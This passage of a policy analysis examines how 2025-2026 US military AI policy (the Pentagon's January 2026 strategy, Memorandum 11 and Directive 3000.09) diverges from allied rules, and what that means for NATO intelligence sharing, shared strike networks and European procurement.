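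The missing endorsements probably matter little in NATO members' daily work. Poland and the Baltic states remain committed to NATO's six principles, so their absence from the Spanish list gives allies no new reason to distrust their systems. The end of the declaration's working groups may matter more, because the groups gave the United States and its allies a place to compare how they implemented their commitments. REAIM could provide another, but it would help little with American software unless the United States took part.

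## Allied forces under diverging rules, 2025 to 2026

While American diplomats withdrew their support from international texts on military AI, the Pentagon was changing its own policy. This may make it harder for allied forces to work together, depending on which rules have changed and whether those rules were what made cooperation difficult.

### The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy

Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, issued the strategy on 9 January 2026 as a six-page memorandum. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) counts it as the third such strategy in four years. Hegseth wants an "AI-first" force and launched seven projects to lead the way. One develops AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Another gives commercial AI models to the department's three million military and civilian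 personnel. Most of the orders have short deadlines:

| Time allowed | What must happen |
|---|---|
| 7 days | an office that refuses a data request from the central AI office justifies the refusal |
| 30 days | each service, command and agency names at least three more projects to speed up |
| 90 days | the central AI office sets benchmarks for the "objectivity" of models |
| 180 days | contracts for AI services include "any lawful use" language |
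| six months | the units due to use each of the seven projects carry out its first demonstration |
| 30 days after a model's public release | US forces have the new model |

The last deadline, which repeats with every release, could cause allies the most trouble. Suppose a company releases a new version every two months and US forces install each one within a month. An ally that needs four months to assess a version, starting when US forces install it, will approve version one just as those forces move to version three. American test results would also go out of date sooner, so accepting them would save the ally less work.

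Hegseth defends this pace by arguing that military AI is a race in which the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how closely a system's behaviour matches what its users intend. The Department of War gives no estimate of either risk, and the balance surely differs between a tool that drafts memos and one that picks targets. Allied troops on the same battlefield would also bear some of the risk without taking part in the decision.

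The strategy redefines responsible AI. Under that heading, Hegseth rules out models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful, and models whose suppliers restrict lawful military uses. The strategy neither mentions nor cancels the five ethical principles of 2020, but it orders the central AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the new directives.

"Any lawful use" means that the military may use a model for anything the law permits, even if the supplier's terms of service would previously have forbidden it. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic in February and March, after the company rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance.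 The standard is difficult for allies because the law differs from country to country. Germany and Britain have joined treaties that the United States has not, including the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, so a use that is lawful for an American unit may be unlawful for a German one.

A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that Congress has not written into law. The ethical principles are departmental policy, so in principle the board could waive them. Hegseth also wants "reciprocity" in security accreditation, so that one part of the department accepts another's approval of software. The strategy does not extend this reciprocity to allies, whom it mentions only once, as a source of access, capabilities, investment and insights.

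One order requires Pentagon programme managers to buy systems in replaceable modules and document the connections well enough for an outside company to add its own parts. If the Pentagon shares that documentation with allies, they may find it easier to connect their equipment to American systems, even as the rules for using those systems diverge.

### Memorandum 11

President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), or Memorandum 11, on 5 June. It covers the intelligence agencies as well as the military and replaces a memorandum from the Biden administration. Trump blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed AI adoption, and orders agencies to give their staff the most advanced models "without delay".

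The memorandum gives testing more weight than the January strategy does. Its four pillars are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under assurance, AI systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test them rigorously. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 120 days, until early October, to submit standard testing methods for review. Commanders remain accountable for lawful use.

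Much of this matches NATO's list. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is close to NATO's governability. But it has no equivalent of explainability and traceability, and the only bias it mentions is ideological. A vehicle detector that works badly on one country's trucks would fail the reliability requirement, but the memorandum would not require anyone to look for that bias.

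The memorandum calls for interoperability only between American agencies. It mentions allies in a passage on foreign threats, which directs intelligence agencies to study foreign AI technologies, and foreign "AI governance and policies", that threaten American security or competitiveness. The State Department is to plan how to work with allies against those threats. The passage does not specify which countries' policies it covers. Common test methods would be more useful to a German assessor, and the new American methods could be a starting point for them if the government publishes them.

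### What remains of the older American rules

The most important older rule is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The current public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), aims to make failures less likely and limit their consequences. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, except for some systems such as supervised defences against incoming missiles.

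The 2023 revision also wrote ethical principles into the directive, so these still apply to new weapons. It lengthened the document from 15 pages to 24, but Breaking Defense reported at the time that it imposed no major new limits. Advocates and experts thought a flowchart and a new working group would help developers by making the approval process clear, so some of the extra text may have saved time.

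Memorandum 11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so it is unclear how much of the review will survive. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) covers a letter to Hegseth in which Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and former Marine, warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire on allied forces or civilian deaths in host countries. A host government might then restrict American bases or overflights, and an adversary could try to provoke such an accident by manipulating a hastily fielded system. The warning is speculative, but a measure of deployment speed would miss this risk, since a weapon that arrives a year early is of little use if the country it must fly from withdraws permission.

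The directive covers weapons, which leaves out much of the AI that allies share. Software that only recommends targets to a person may therefore not be subject to its review. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the directive also has no specific testing protocols for AI.

Allies disagreed about autonomous weapons well before 2025. Germany's 2021 coalition agreement rejected lethal weapons that operate entirely outside human control, although that coalition has since lost power. In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement at the UN talks on autonomous weapons, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Australia did not join them. The United States rejects the phrase, while Britain uses it but accepts that limits set in advance can count as such control. In practice, Britain may be closer to the United States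 than to states that want a person to approve every attack.

### Conflicting intelligence from 32 countries

Intelligence officers already have to combine AI products made under different national rules. Major General Paul Lynch, a British Royal Marine who directs NATO's intelligence policy, described the difficulties at a conference in Denver in May 2026. Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* reports the speech.

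Lynch wants commanders to receive commercial satellite data combined with national imagery as quickly as operations demand. To reach them, the data must pass through 32 national classification systems, and through contracts and laws that mostly predate the technology. Commercial data now enters NATO mainly through "exceptions and workarounds". This obstacle comes from differences between national secrecy rules. It predates responsible-AI principles and would remain if they were abolished.

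He also described two allies whose models, each trained on its own country's images and labels, send a NATO commander contradictory reports. Suppose one model identifies an object as a missile launcher and the other identifies it as a truck, both with 90 percent confidence. Suppose also that in tests at that confidence level, the first model was right nine times out of ten and the second only six. The commander should give more weight to the first report, but can do so only if both countries measured accuracy in a comparable way and passed on the results.

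The obstacle here is a missing rule. Lynch asks for agreed standards on how countries train and document their models, how they label AI-produced intelligence, and how much confidence each use requires. NATO's traceability and reliability principles support the same aims but are too general to settle these questions. A detailed standard would add work for each country's developers but save time for the commander, who would otherwise have to ask both governments for an explanation. Lynch expects the next three years to determine whether NATO agrees on standards before the technology outpaces them.

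His account does not depend on the change in American policy. But he noted that the United States and some others already use AI to process imagery, while some allies are still considering basic questions about it. A faster American programme could widen that gap and would also produce more intelligence for allies to use.

### Three allies on one strike network

Disagreement about the use of force may be more serious. In *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, Oktenli (2026) imagines three allies that share a network for finding and striking targets. The first requires a person to authorise each engagement. The second lets the system attack on its own inside an area commanders have approved in advance. The third treats the same attack as routine self-defence, which needs no specific authorisation.

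Suppose the cautious ally's radar detects a launcher inside the approved area. The network passes the position to a drone belonging to the ally that treats the strike as self-defence, and the drone attacks within seconds. The cautious ally has taken part in a strike that its own rules forbid. Nobody decided beforehand whether responsibility would lie with the state that owned the drone, the state that supplied the radar data, or the commander whose settings allowed the attack.

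Oktenli proposes that each state declare its threshold in a form software can read before the allies use a shared system. The system would apply the strictest declared threshold by default and record which one it applied. The allies would also practise handling such disagreements in exercises. In this case, a person would have to approve every strike, including those by the two allies that do not require it.

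The effect of requiring human approval depends on how many targets arrive at once. If ten drones will reach a base in 60 seconds and an operator needs ten seconds to approve each shot, one operator can approve only six. Two operators could approve all ten, as could one if the rules let a single approval cover the whole group. The delay therefore depends on staffing and the design of the approval step as well as on the threshold. For a strike planned days ahead, an extra ten seconds would hardly matter.

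It may also be hard to say which threshold is strictest. One ally might require human approval but allow attacks on people, while another allows autonomous attacks but only on vehicles. A system that respected both rules would attack only vehicles, and only with approval, which is stricter than either country's own rule. The European Union's defence fund also has a specific rule for attacks on people. According to the law firm CMS, it excludes systems without meaningful human control over strikes on individuals. With many allies, the combined rules could become so restrictive that some would keep their best weapons off the network, reducing the interoperability the combined rules were meant to preserve.

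Oktenli considers the objection that a coalition's commander can settle such questions, and answers that autonomous systems are fast precisely because they leave out the commander's deliberate decision. This is true at the moment of attack, but commanders also make decisions beforehand, when they set the approved area or configure the network, and they could settle much of the disagreement then. Oktenli also assumes that NATO has largely succeeded in making the machines work together, which is hard to reconcile with the workarounds Lynch describes. If data still crosses borders slowly, a fully shared strike network may be some way off, and Oktenli concedes that the problem is "not yet a live crisis".

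### National caveats and the cluster-munitions precedent

Coalition members have long operated under different rules. Governments attach national caveats to the forces they contribute, limiting where those forces may go or what they may do. In Afghanistan, Germany kept most of its troops in the north. In coalition air campaigns, a national representative with a "red card" could stop that country's aircraft from attacking a target. Commanders disliked caveats because they made planning harder, but the coalitions continued to operate.

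The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions covers cooperation between allies who disagree about whether to ban a type of weapon. Britain, France and Germany joined it, and the United States did not. Article 21 allows members to take part in military operations with non-members that might use the banned weapons. A member still may not use them itself, or expressly request their use when the choice of munition is within its exclusive control. It must also tell its partners about its obligations and try to discourage them from using the weapons.

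The same approach would give the three allies an alternative to the strictest threshold. The commander could assign urgent air defence to the ally that treats it as self-defence, and planned strikes to the one that requires approval. Each would follow its own rule without waiting for another country's operator. This would take more planning, and the force would be less flexible if the ally assigned to a task ran out of missiles.

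The cluster munitions precedent is weaker when machines send targets to one another. A cluster bomb belongs to one country, and its aircrew know they are dropping it, whereas a cautious ally contributes radar data to the shared network without knowing which weapon will use it. Article 21's tests are whether a state expressly requested a weapon and controlled the choice, and these are difficult to apply when software matches targets to weapons. A red card is also useless if its holder has only three seconds to object to a strike.

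Allies could write their national restrictions into the software. A cautious ally might mark its radar data as usable only for strikes that a person has approved, and the network would then look for another source before attacking autonomously. This approach uses Oktenli's idea of machine-readable declarations, but each country's restrictions would apply only to its own weapons and data. It would probably slow operations less than holding every ally to the strictest member's threshold, except when the cautious ally has the only radar in range.

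### American systems in European forces

The change in Washington also affects what European governments buy. The Estonian centre ICDS (2026) argues that Europeans had assumed American policy would stay within the principles both sides accepted, and that weapons bought from the United States would continue to comply with them. In its view, competition with China led the second Trump administration to set aside many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy. ICDS thinks Europe should be able to use military AI without American help. It recommends faster, coordinated adoption and a European AI industry, and does not treat safety and speed as alternatives.

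A separate European industry could create a different gap. GLOBSEC US Foundation's *AI and Allied Defence* compares NATO, which prioritizes the ability of forces to work together, with the EU, which prioritizes technological sovereignty and a resilient industry. It considers competing approaches less dangerous than "unmanaged decoupling", in which the two develop incompatible data systems and testing arrangements. This concern is mainly institutional and applies even if American policy changes back. A European model that depends on no American supplier would still need documentation that an American officer could use.

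Until such alternatives exist, allies that buy American systems inherit some American choices. The Pentagon now requires rapid updates and no usage limits as conditions of purchase, and a supplier has good reason to design its main product for its largest customer. An ally that buys the same product, as NATO did with Maven, may receive updates faster than it can test them, or documentation that covers what the Pentagon needs to know but omits information the ally needs.

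An ally that buys an American system does not have to adopt the American threshold for using force. A German unit can require a person to confirm every target the system suggests, and JSP 936 requires British teams to assess an imported system against British policy. Allies can also negotiate their own contracts, so a Dutch contract need not include the "any lawful use" term found in an American one. A buyer will find it much harder to change the model's training data or internal workings. Even the US Air Force told GAO that suppliers of proprietary models disclosed too little about them, and a small ally has less bargaining power. Several allies buying together could demand the same test data and advance notice of updates, giving each a better chance of checking a new version before its forces depend on it.
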